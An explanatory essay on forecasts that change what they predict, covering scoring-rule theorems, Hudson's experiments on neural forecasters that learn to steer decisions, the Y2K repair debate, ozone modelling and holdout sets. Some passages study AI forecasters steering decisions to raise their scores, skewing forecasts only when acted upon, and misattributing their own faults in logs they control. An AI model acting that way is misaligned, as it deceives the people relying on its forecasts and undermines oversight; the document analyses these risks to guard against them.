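A numerical example from Boeken and colleagues can be applied to the two repair methods. Suppose the company uses method B only if the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. An honest forecaster gets method A and scores −0.25. A forecaster who announces 40% for both gets method B and scores −0.21, even though its forecast for B is 15 percentage points too high. Choosing at random some of the time doesn't solve the problem either. If the company ignores the forecasts in a third of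 cases and picks a method at random, the honest forecaster scores about −0.24 and the dishonest one about −0.22.

No sensible company would decide this way, so the theorem does not imply that forecasters will usually lie. It does show that a proper scoring rule is not enough to ensure honesty. Whoever pays the forecaster must also know something about how people use the forecasts, or pay for something other than ordinary accuracy.

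### Changing what the forecaster earns

One remedy is to score the forecaster by how well things turn out for the decision-maker. If the company values a successful repair at 1 and a failed one at 0, the honest forecaster scores 0.5 on average and the misleading one 0.25. Boeken and colleagues show in their Theorem 3 that a correct forecast then gets the highest expected score, if the decision-maker always takes the action that is best according to the forecast and the forecast affects the outcome only through that action.

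A forecaster can earn this payment without reporting accurate probabilities. One who gives method A 99% and method B 1% earns as much as one who tells the truth, because the company uses method A either way. The company must also put a value on every outcome, for example by deciding how many hours without electricity are as bad as one fire. Hudson notes that such values are hard to specify, and that the payment scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or can honestly report. The scheme also gives the forecaster a stake in results, which proposals for oracle AIs try to avoid.

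Adding a small reward for accuracy makes the forecaster state the right probability for the chosen action. Theorem 4 puts both the value of the outcome and the accuracy score on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the accuracy score by a number smaller than the gap in expected value between any two actions, so that no gain in accuracy can justify a worse action. In the repair example the gap is 0.25, so the company could use a multiplier of 0.2 and measure accuracy as one minus the squared penalty. The expected payments would be:

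- 0.65 for honest forecasts
- 0.60 for giving method A 99%
- 0.41 for steering the company to method B.

The company would have to know the minimum gap before it receives the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable for a choice such as whether to perform a risky operation, where the stakes are plainly large. The forecaster can still give any forecast for method B that makes method A look better.

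A company that can't put a value on outcomes could instead remove the reward for predictability. It would score only the mismatch between the forecast and the actual probability, $(x-p)^2$, and leave out $p(1-p)$. The difficulty is that nobody knows $p$. Boeken and colleagues show in Theorem 5 and its corollary that an unbiased estimate of the mismatch, one that is right on average, is enough to reward correct forecasts for the actions that occur. If $n$ cases had the same forecast and the same action, and the event happened in a share $\hat{p}$ of them, the estimate is

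$$(\hat{p} - x)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for chance, since the observed share will differ somewhat from even a perfect forecast. If the forecast for method B is 25% and the method succeeds in three of ten repairs, the estimate is $0.0025 - 0.0233$, or about −0.02. A single estimate can be negative even though the true mismatch is never below zero.

The estimate needs at least two comparable cases for each action that occurs, so it can't score a forecast about a single dam. It also removes the reward for steering without adding a penalty. In the repair example, the forecaster that lies about method A has an expected mismatch of zero, the same as the honest forecaster, because both are right about the method the company uses.

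### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy uses a rival forecaster. Each of two forecasters receives the other's penalty minus its own, so whatever one gains the other loses. If they announce $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the chosen action, the first one's expected score is

$$\big[(x_2-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] - \big[(x_1-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = (x_2-p)^2 - (x_1-p)^2.$$

The reward for predictability cancels out because an event that is easier to predict helps both forecasters equally. This has the same effect as estimating the mismatch, but it works on a single case.

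It also penalizes the lie about method A, provided the company believes the more favourable forecast for each method. Suppose both forecasters give method A 20% and method B 25%. The company uses B, and each forecaster has an expected score of zero. If one of them instead tells the truth about A, the company switches to A, and the honest forecaster gains an expected 0.09 while the other loses the same amount. Exaggeration is penalized too. If one forecaster gives method B 60% to get it chosen, the other can gain about 0.12 by stating the true 25%. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasters report the truth about that action.

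A company may find it hard to always believe the more favourable forecast when its forecasters disagree. If it has two forecasters and its preferences meet a standard consistency condition, it can average their forecasts instead. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh several who understate how good the best action would be.

Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules can achieve this result without putting values on the outcomes, and he concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The main theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the list of actions is sufficiently detailed. Hudson illustrates the second assumption with a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about individual dishes. A forecaster can still affect the meal by predicting that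 the professor won't enjoy it, because he may then order something cheap.

To apply the remedy to an AI that controls a switch, the company would have to take the decision away from the forecasting system and give it to someone who hears competing forecasts. If one of the competing forecasters also controlled the switch, it could ignore its rival's forecast, so the rival could no longer correct a false claim by changing the decision.

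### Planning for a score and selection by training

A scoring rule can reward steering even if no system responds to the reward. To steer by planning, a system would have to model how its forecast affects events and choose the forecast with the best expected score. Training can also produce steering without such planning if developers keep the versions that happened to score well.

AI safety researchers discussed these possibilities before most of the theorems above appeared. Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* uses an imaginary prediction machine to explore oracle AIs and "inner optimizers", which are search processes that arise inside a trained system. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, suggested that the machine might model the Predict-O-Matic only as an object that makes accurate predictions, without recognizing that the object is itself. Such a machine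 would have no reason to plan around its own influence.

Even if that argument holds, selection can still favor a model that steers outcomes. Suppose a company tries two forecasting models, each on 100 power lines with a 30% risk of fire if the power stays on. It cuts the power to a line whenever the model's forecast for leaving it on reaches 50%. One model forecasts 30%, so the power stays on and its average penalty is about 0.21. The other has a flaw that makes it forecast 50%, so the company cuts the power to all its lines. That model is then scored on its forecasts for lines with the power cut, and its average penalty is about 0.03. If the company keeps the model with the lower penalty, it keeps the flawed one, even if neither model represents its score or itself.

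Hudson lists this kind of selection among four routes to steering. He cites Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) on hidden incentives to shift the data, in connection with population-based training. In that method, developers train many versions of a model and copy the more successful ones. Competition between companies could have a similar effect if customers buy the system with the best record. The other three routes are a model that searches for high-scoring forecasts, a model trained on historical data that behaves differently once it can influence events, and training methods that don't rely on gradients.

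Training a forecaster on past data in the usual way does not reward it for steering outcomes. Each adjustment compares its forecasts with outcomes that have already happened, so a different forecast cannot change them. Repeated retraining can therefore settle on a correct forecast, as in the earlier examples, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that several similar procedures end at or near one under suitable conditions. If there are several correct forecasts, the one the system reaches depends on factors such as its starting point, not on which scores best. This applies only to the adjustments themselves, and developers bring the incentive back if they then choose among finished models by their scores in use.

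Tests on historical data could reveal a flaw like the one above, because the model would exaggerate there too and its forecasts could be compared with recorded fires. The same tests could miss steering by a planning system, which might report its actual predictions on historical data, where they can't change the outcome, and skew them only when it predicts that people will act on them.

Hudson tested the incentive on small neural networks in a simulated decision problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. The decision-maker usually chose the actions that the forecasts made look best. During training, the networks received credit for how their forecasts changed that choice, so steering it could directly improve their scores.

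Networks trained this way became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Hudson explains that the problem compounds because a network that forecasts an action badly scores better by steering the decision-maker away from that action, so training does little to correct the forecast. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

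In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Removing the credit for influencing the decision reduced the steering. Zero-sum training between two different forecasts from the same network reduced it faster and further, possibly because the decision-maker then tried a wider range of actions. The experiments show that networks can learn to steer when training rewards it, and that changing the training can reduce the steering. Because Hudson built that reward in on purpose, the experiments don't measure how often steering would arise in a system whose developers had only rewarded accuracy on past data.

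## Y2K and the evidence an averted disaster leaves

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting a defect in how computers stored dates. Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. People who had worked on the repairs said they had averted a disaster, while sceptics said none would have happened without the repairs. The two sides still disagree, even though Y2K left far more evidence than a single dam that holds after its operators lower the water level.

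### The defect and its repair

Because memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, many programs stored a year as its last two digits, so 98 meant 1998. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their hardware and software.

The defect causes errors when a program compares two dates. To find the age of someone born in 1940, a program running in 1999 subtracts 40 from 99 and gets 59. In 2000 it subtracts 40 from 0 and gets −40. It may then stop, print −40, or drop the minus sign and continue with an age of 40, which is wrong but plausible. A program may also treat a bank card that expires in "01" as having expired in 1901.

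Some Y2K errors appear before the new year. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalled working at a British bank in 1986, when it was installing accounting software with two-digit dates. His manager, who was in charge of computer security, warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before 2000, because their end dates would then fall in the new century. The 90-day deposits would fail next, and ordinary current accounts would fail at the new year. The bank installed the software anyway and later paid heavily to repair it.

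Organisations began their repairs by listing their systems and marking the ones they could not work without. Programmers then searched the code for dates. The New York Review of Books described the obvious correction, which was to expand every two-digit year to four digits by inserting "19" or "20". This was simple in principle but tedious, because programs handled dates in many obscure ways.

A quicker method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for choosing the century. With a "pivot year" of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The rule stops working as the pivot year approaches. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), also warns about systems that exchange dates but use different pivots. If one system uses 30 and another uses 20, the first reads "25" as 2025 and the second reads it as 1925. According to the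 committee, most repairs outside the United States set the computer's clock back, which only postponed the problem.

Engineers tested a system by setting its clock forward to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened. They tested programs separately at first and then in combination, since a repaired program could still receive bad dates from another. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency call system broke down during such tests on 29 December 1999.

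The same test, run on an unrepaired system, showed what the defect would do if nobody acted. Engineers could therefore check a no-action forecast for one system at a time and still repair the system afterwards. The electricity company in the earlier examples can't do this, because it can't go through the same windy night twice.

### Forecasts with and without repairs

Many of the most alarming statements about Y2K were no-action forecasts. The London consultancy Z/Yen wrote in *Y2K In 1999* that power stations would have failed and people would have died if everyone had done nothing. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Y2K council, said shortly after the date change that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as we know it would end if nobody did anything more.

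Other forecasts took the repairs into account. In March 1998 Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, concluded in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that federal agencies would not repair all their essential systems in time at their current pace. The work then sped up. By November 1999 the government reported that it had repaired 99% of those systems (Dorobek, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*, 1999). Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns" (CBS News, *Clinton Y2K Concerns*).

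Clinton's forecast was right, but it did not contradict Koskinen's experts, who had predicted what would happen without further repairs. People who cite the quiet new year as proof that the experts were wrong are confusing that conditional forecast with a forecast of what would actually happen.

Few forecasters gave probabilities. Anderson did at a seminar in Cambridge in July 1998, when large British companies were already spending heavily on repairs. He gave the following rough chances:

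- 5% for serious disruption across Britain, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours
- 15% for lesser but still significant disruption, for example of local utilities
- 60% for disruption caused indirectly by business failures overseas
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy.

The actual result came closest to the last of these, although a single outcome can't show whether his probabilities were sound.

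Tests refuted one influential forecast before the date change. Many machines contain embedded chips, small processors that control equipment such as lifts and factory machinery, and nobody knew how many of them depended on the date. The Senate committee reports that in late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The New York Review of Books gave the number of chips in the world as about 50 billion, so the expected number of failures fell from at least a billion to about 500,000.

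Forecasts of Y2K failures could also cause damage themselves. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. If enough people had withdrawn cash for fear that banks would fail, banks with sound software could have run short, as in Merton's parable. At least one bank did run out of cash and close for a day, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations to coordinate work between countries. The Center found no real panic and credited this to people's correct belief that the world was ready.

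### What the repairs cost and what still failed

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. The Senate committee collected several estimates, including two from the research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation, and the cooperation center made its own.

| Spending covered | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States | About $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
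| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

The estimates for the United States differ by a factor of more than two. The committee gives the federal cost as $8.5 billion elsewhere in the same report. It explains that organisations had no agreed way to count costs, and that many assumed a dollar per line of code. Some of the spending was not purely a Y2K cost, because it bought equipment that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway. The often repeated figure of $500 billion has the weakest source.

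The committee listed failures around the new year in dozens of countries but found no serious disruption anywhere. In the United States, the ground-based part of a satellite intelligence system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January. A court in the Italian city of Bari lost its data for 1999. Dialysis machines failed in Egypt, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange miscalculated option prices.

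It compiled the list from sources it considered reliable but did not verify each incident or establish that Y2K had caused it. Some entries, such as a half-hour power cut in Nevada, probably have nothing to do with dates. Others resulted from the repairs. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to prevent Y2K errors put wrong data on utility bills, and 20,000 customers received their corrected bills a month late. A telephone company had to reprint the government pages of Milwaukee's directory because its updated software had filled them with mistakes.

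### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin questioned Y2K spending in newspaper articles before the date change and set out his full argument in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). He accepts that some repairs prevented minor problems, but he argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His alternative was a vigorous effort on the few systems that had to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system, and "fix on failure" for the rest, meaning that organisations would repair them only if they broke.

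His main evidence comes from countries and organisations that prepared little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most campaigners thought even these repairs inadequate. Taskforce 2000, a British business body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy's problems were no more serious than those of Australia, whose government estimated that the country had spent A$12 billion on Y2K. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

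Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, and no critical system failures were reported. Gartner had predicted that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Applying that ratio to the 1999 record, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

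This inference is weaker than the comparison with Italy. Organisations had a reason to start with the systems that would fail first, as with the 180-day deposits at Anderson's bank. A quiet 1999 could therefore mean that the risk was low or that the early repairs had worked, the same ambiguity as a year of power cuts without fires. A limited period without failures also can't show that the failure rate was exactly zero.

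His argument about embedded chips has held up better. A machine with a built-in clock loses the date whenever someone changes its battery. If it needed the correct date to work, it would already have failed, so engineers were unlikely to have designed critical equipment that way. The tests in late 1999 also supported his argument.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to decision-makers' incentives. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money, but could lose a lawsuit or ruin their career if something broke. A manager who recommended repairing everything took almost no risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. These incentives make overspending likely, but they would have existed whether or not the danger was real.

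### How well the replies hold up

Robin Guenier, the director of Taskforce 2000, answered the sceptics in *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000). The Senate committee and the cooperation center gave similar answers. Their replies cover dependence on computers, help from abroad, small firms' ability to cope, and unreported faults.

Guenier pointed out that countries that prepared little often depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This is convincing for poor countries. Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that countries relying on older software should have had more trouble, since the defect came from old programming habits. However, the Irish Times' *Italians unfazed by forecasts of millennium bug Armageddon* described Italy as having fewer computerised public services than other industrial countries, so Guenier's explanation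 may partly hold for Italy.

The cooperation center tried to account for how much each country depended on automated systems by adjusting an index of Y2K spending for the number of such systems. The index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of 159 to 1. The center presents this range as much smaller than the raw difference in spending, but the range also shows that countries with the same number of systems could spend very different amounts. Cheaper labour and unrecorded costs might explain some of the gap.

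Sweden's first place in the index is also evidence against Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries made a large, systematic effort. The Senate committee cites analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States.

A stronger reply is that countries that started late had help from abroad. In 1996, repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. According to the cooperation center, automated tools instead cut the cost to a few cents per line. That would lower the cost of repairing a 300,000-line program from at least $300,000 to roughly $10,000. Late starters could also look up which equipment others had found safe, and multinational companies repaired their own sites in countries whose governments did little.

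Quiggin replies that if waiting was so much cheaper, Australia should have waited too. That may be right for Australia, but somebody had to build the tools and test the equipment first. The comparison with Italy therefore measures what a country gained by doing more of its own repairs while others did theirs, not what would have happened if every country had waited.

Italy was also less passive than the comparison suggests. The Irish Times reported that Italy planned to halt 48 long-distance trains just before midnight and had set up a control room in Rome with officials from ministries, the central bank and the utilities. Guenier says that large Italian companies did not ignore the problem. If so, Italy is an example of limited, well-chosen preparation, which is close to the policy Quiggin recommends.

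Guenier said that many small firms could write invoices by hand while they repaired their software. The President's council similarly noted that over 70% of companies in surveys had Y2K faults before the new year without the public noticing. Quiggin treats this as a concession because it means that "fix on failure" worked, and he is right about small firms.

That conclusion is harder to extend to a large bank, which can't process millions of accounts by hand. Anderson had spent years around bank computer systems and thought that a bank could collapse overnight without them, but that major changes to their software could take years. A bank that waited for its systems to fail might not have had time to fix them. Fix on failure also works best when few organisations need programmers at the same time.

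The remaining reply is that many faults went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Germany and Britain, had reported no incidents to the cooperation center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. According to the committee's list, more than 15% of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, staff or production systems. If that is accurate, Quiggin understates the trouble when he says unprepared small firms had few or no problems.

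Underreporting makes it impossible to compare countries by counting faults. Japan has one of the longest entries on the committee's list, which includes even faults in bicycle parking machines, but this may only mean that Japanese organisations reported more carefully, as in the earlier example of crimes that are recorded only where police patrol. But a company can hide a faulty payroll much more easily than a country can hide a week without electricity, so unreported faults don't explain why places that prepared little had no disasters.

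### Three claims that people run together

The argument about Y2K mixes up three claims that each need different evidence: that the defects were real, that they would have caused a disaster if nobody had repaired them, and that the money was well spent.

The defects were clearly real. Programmers found them by reading the code and reproduced them in tests with clocks set forward, and unrepaired systems failed as predicted in January 2000. Quiggin disputes this only for the lifts, vehicles and vending machines that campaigners listed alongside mainframe business software.

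The evidence on whether unrepaired Y2K defects would have caused a disaster is mixed. Some of the best comes from Anderson, because it does not depend on what happened after the repairs. In 1999 he examined returns from Cambridge University, a federation of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges with hospital staff, particle accelerators, an aerial photography unit and the equivalent of several hotels. Some building access controls, burglar alarms, laboratory instruments and other systems would have failed. But none of the defects found by then would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if ignored until January 2000.

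Anderson concluded that small business owners who were doing nothing about the bug were behaving rationally. He admitted that the returns contained errors, although he thought they overstated the problem, since one department had tried to claim a new microwave oven. His evidence also came from a university, whose systems differ from those of a bank or a power grid. His findings, the chip tests and the experience of small firms make it unlikely that scattered small failures would have added up to a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about large central systems, which nearly everyone repaired.

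Better evidence on those systems may once have existed, because every large organisation that tested its software before repairing it learned something about what would have gone wrong. Anderson complained that many had spent a fortune on the problem and refused to share their findings.

The third claim does not follow from the second. Suppose that without repairs there was a 5% chance of a disaster costing $4 trillion, an expected loss of $200 billion. Repairing the critical systems costs $20 billion and cuts the chance to 0.5%. Repairing everything else costs another $80 billion and removes the remaining risk. (These figures are invented.)

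| | Cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing critical systems | $20 billion | $180 billion |
| Repairing everything else | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Whole programme | $100 billion | $200 billion |

The whole programme is much better than doing nothing, yet four-fifths of the money goes to work that prevents less damage than it costs. The programme's defenders and critics who say most of the spending was wasted could therefore both be right. The Senate committee overlooked this when it judged that the consequences of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". Dire consequences are a reason to act, but a lesser effort might have avoided most of them.

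Whether the spending was justified also depends on what people knew at the time. Guenier compares it to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house doesn't burn down. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls the spending wasteful only because little went wrong at new year. But insurance can still be overpriced, and buyers should reconsider when they learn that the risk is smaller than they thought. Guenier says he knew of no major organisation that scaled its project down as it learned more. He takes this as a sign that the uncertainty lasted to the end, but it is also what we would expect if Quiggin is right about the incentives.

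*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) observed a notable lack of discussion afterwards about whether the Y2K spending had been justified. Most people were content that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side". The paper describes Y2K as an unexpected case of the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible danger before the science is fully certain. The companies and governments that championed the repairs routinely opposed the same reasoning on global warming.

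The official reviews did not supply the missing evidence. Australia's 17-page report did not compare costs and benefits, and the final report of the US President's council was about 30 pages long. The Senate committee had held 35 hearings to press organisations to make repairs, so its review partly judged its own work. Quiggin had been a public sceptic since 1999. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, he found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

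### Why the ozone layer is a better-understood case

In the 1980s scientists warned that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and that skin cancer would increase. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* describes a critic who later cited the warnings as an example of a predicted disaster that never came. The post argues that it never came partly because of the Protocol. It calls the prevention paradox the "prophet's paradox".

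Defenders of the Y2K repairs give the same answer, but the evidence for it is stronger in the case of ozone. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were the main cause of ozone loss. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a lone oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine free to destroy more ozone. Chemists measured the rates of these reactions in laboratories, and the rates do not depend on whether governments sign a treaty. Scientists had also observed severe ozone loss over Antarctica before the Montreal Protocol took effect.

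Researchers use "world avoided" simulations to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. They build a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and sunlight and run it with actual emissions. If the results match the measured ozone, they run the model again with CFC emissions that keep growing. The second run loses far more ozone, and the difference between the two runs is the Protocol's estimated effect.

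Nobody can check the second run against observations. Its result also depends on how fast CFC use would have grown, which chemistry alone can't determine because companies might have cut back for other reasons. But the same reactions operate in both runs, so if a model reproduces the real atmosphere, there is some reason to trust its second run. Laboratory measurements also provide separate information about the original risk, which could not be distinguished from the effect of the action using the fire rate on the power lines.

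For Y2K, the tests with clocks set forward could have served as the laboratory measurements, since they showed how individual programs failed. Researchers lacked a reliable model of how the failures would combine. They would have needed to know how many faulty payrolls, payment systems and telephone exchanges an economy can withstand at once, and how quickly people could repair them. The cooperation center, which was sure it had helped avert a crisis, conceded that no one will ever know the full extent of the threat.

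### When one AI forecasts, repairs and keeps the records

Evidence about Y2K survives largely because many people with different interests were involved. Auditors and economists made forecasts, and programmers in thousands of organisations made the repairs. GAO asked for independent verification of tests on government programs. Journalists reported faults that governments had left out of their own reports. A sceptic like Anderson could examine his own university's systems. Organisations also made different decisions, so Italy could be compared with Australia.

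If one AI had made all the Y2K repairs, much of the evidence about whether they were needed would be missing. Suppose it forecasts widespread failures, repairs every system it can reach and reports that it corrected two million defects. Since it applies the same policy everywhere, no unprepared country or small firm is left for comparison. The AI supplies both the defect count and the judgement that the defects were dangerous. Once it has overwritten the old code, nobody else can set the clock forward to see whether the original program would have failed.

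The record of failures becomes less reliable too. When a county sends out wrong bills in January, an investigator has to decide whether the cause was an old defect or a bad repair. If the AI keeps the only log, it makes that decision about its own work. It could blame the old software for a fault it introduced, which would make the original danger look greater. Even an honest AI could make this error if it wrongly believed its repair was sound.

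Keeping copies of the unrepaired software would preserve some of the evidence. Outsiders could then run a sample of it with the clock set forward and count the failures. This would test whether the defects were real but would not settle whether they would have caused a disaster. For Y2K, that remained uncertain even with many independent observers.

AI systems already find software flaws on a large scale, but people still do much of the remaining work. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* describes how Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations searched for security flaws in 2026 with an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model also identified more than 23,000 possible flaws in open-source software, of which maintainers had patched 97 at the time. People had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, and design and test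 the fix, so someone other than the AI checked whether a flaw was real before anyone repaired it.

The repairs carry risks here as well. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes a week of outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. People can see those outages but not the attacks that the patches prevented. Independent engineers can confirm that a patched flaw existed, but they can't observe whether an attacker would have found and used it.

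## Ways to find out what would have happened

The most direct way to learn what would have happened without an action is to withhold the action in a few randomly chosen cases and observe the outcome. The system still makes its forecast in those cases. In an earlier example, power switches that failed by chance had this effect, and the electricity company could also withhold the action on purpose.

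### Leaving five lines on

Suppose the AI gives each of 100 power lines an 80% chance of fire, and the company picks five at random and leaves them on. The households want to know whether this is the accurate AI from the earlier comparison or the alarmist one, whose lines have a true risk of only 16%.

| Fires on the five lines | Chance if the risk is 80% | Chance if the risk is 16% |
|---|---|---|
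| 0 | 0.03% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.01% |

Four fires in five cases are about 149 times as likely if the true risk is 80% as if it is 16%. An observer who started at even odds should then be more than 99% confident that the AI is accurate. A year of attempted cuts with eight fires could not have changed her confidence.

Five lines are too few to detect smaller errors. Four fires are only 1.6 times as likely at a risk of 80% as at 60%, and the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 28% to 99%. The draw must also take place after the AI has recorded its forecasts, and somebody else must run it. An AI that knew which lines would stay on could forecast carefully for those and exaggerate the risk for the rest.

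*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar arrangement for hospitals. A random group of patients, the holdout set, receives ordinary care without a risk score, and researchers update the model on that group's outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for this group.

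Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure and endangers mother and child. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. Women in the holdout set would get no score, and their doctors would follow the best practice available without one. Some might still get aspirin, so the holdout set measures the risk under ordinary care, which can be lower than the risk with no treatment.

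### Who pays for the evidence

The test does the most harm when the AI is accurate. If the AI is right, leaving five lines on leads to about 4 fires, where shutting them off would have led to 0.4, so the test causes about 3.6 extra fires. If the AI is alarmist, the test causes only 0.4 extra fires, and five groups of households keep their electricity.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how large a holdout set should be. With $N$ patients in all and $n$ in the holdout set, the total cost is

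$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N-n).$$

Here $k_1$ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score fitted to $n$ holdout patients. A larger holdout set improves the score, with diminishing gains, but leaves more patients without one.

As an invented example, suppose that 4% of 10,000 women have complications under ordinary care, and that a score fitted to $n$ women lowers the rate to 2% plus $0.8/n$. Complications are fewest, at about 225, when the holdout set has about 630 women. A holdout set of 100 would lead to about 281 cases because the score would be poor, and one of 3,000 would lead to about 262 because too many women would go without the score.

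Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that holdout sets compare better with the alternatives in large populations. They measure a hospital's loss relative to one that knows every risk exactly. If a hospital uses holdout sets and updates its model more often as the population $N$ grows, this loss can grow in proportion to $N^{2/3}$. If it never updates, or retrains on patients whose treatment the score has influenced, the loss grows at least in proportion to $N$. A population 1,000 times as large would then have about 100 times the loss with holdout sets and at least 1,000 times the loss without them. The proof assumes that the true risks drift over time and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes.

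They concede that holdout sets appear "ethically tenuous", but argue that a holdout set limits the harm from missing forecasts to the people in it, whereas the alternatives give everybody inaccurate ones. They find holdout sets easier to accept for tooth decay than for life-threatening conditions. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, they say, hospitals will have to accept a worse score. Ansari and colleagues add that the ethical objection grows stronger with time, because clinicians come to treat the tool as part of standard care.

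A patient can agree for herself to join a holdout set, but a household can't do this for a power line, because a fire would spread to neighbours who may have refused. Informed consent is also difficult when the size of the risk is in dispute. The company could honestly tell the households only that their chance of a fire might be 16% or might be 80%.

The company is a poor judge of whether to impose this risk, since it may want a good record for its AI and has no home to lose. A regulator accountable to the households has a better claim to decide. It could restrict the draw to lines over bare ground with a fire crew standing by, where a fire would do little damage. The results would then apply only to lines of that kind, and an AI that is accurate there could still overpredict fires in the forest.

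### Weighting rare actions

The company could instead withhold action on randomly chosen lines in every area, but more often where a fire would do less harm. It would then have to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 100 forest lines have a true fire risk of 80% and the company leaves 5% of them on, while 100 lines over bare ground have a true risk of 20% and it leaves half on. It will see about 4 fires on the 5 forest lines and 10 on the 50 lines over bare ground. That is 14 fires on 55 lines, or 25%, although the average risk across all 200 lines is 50%.

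Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each outcome by the probability that the company would leave that line on. If $\pi_i$ is that probability for line $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the line burned, the estimated risk over all $n$ lines is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{left on}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each forest fire counts 20 times and each fire over bare ground twice. The total is 4 × 20 + 10 × 2 = 100 fires on 200 lines, which gives the correct 50%.

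Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, use the same device to keep forecasters honest. In a decision market, experts bet on what would follow from each possible action, and a manager then chooses an action with the help of their forecasts. Chen and colleagues divide an expert's score by the probability of the action that the manager took. If action $a$ has probability $d_a$ and its forecast has an expected score of $s_a$, the overall expected score is

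$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{s_a}{d_a} = \sum_a s_a.$$

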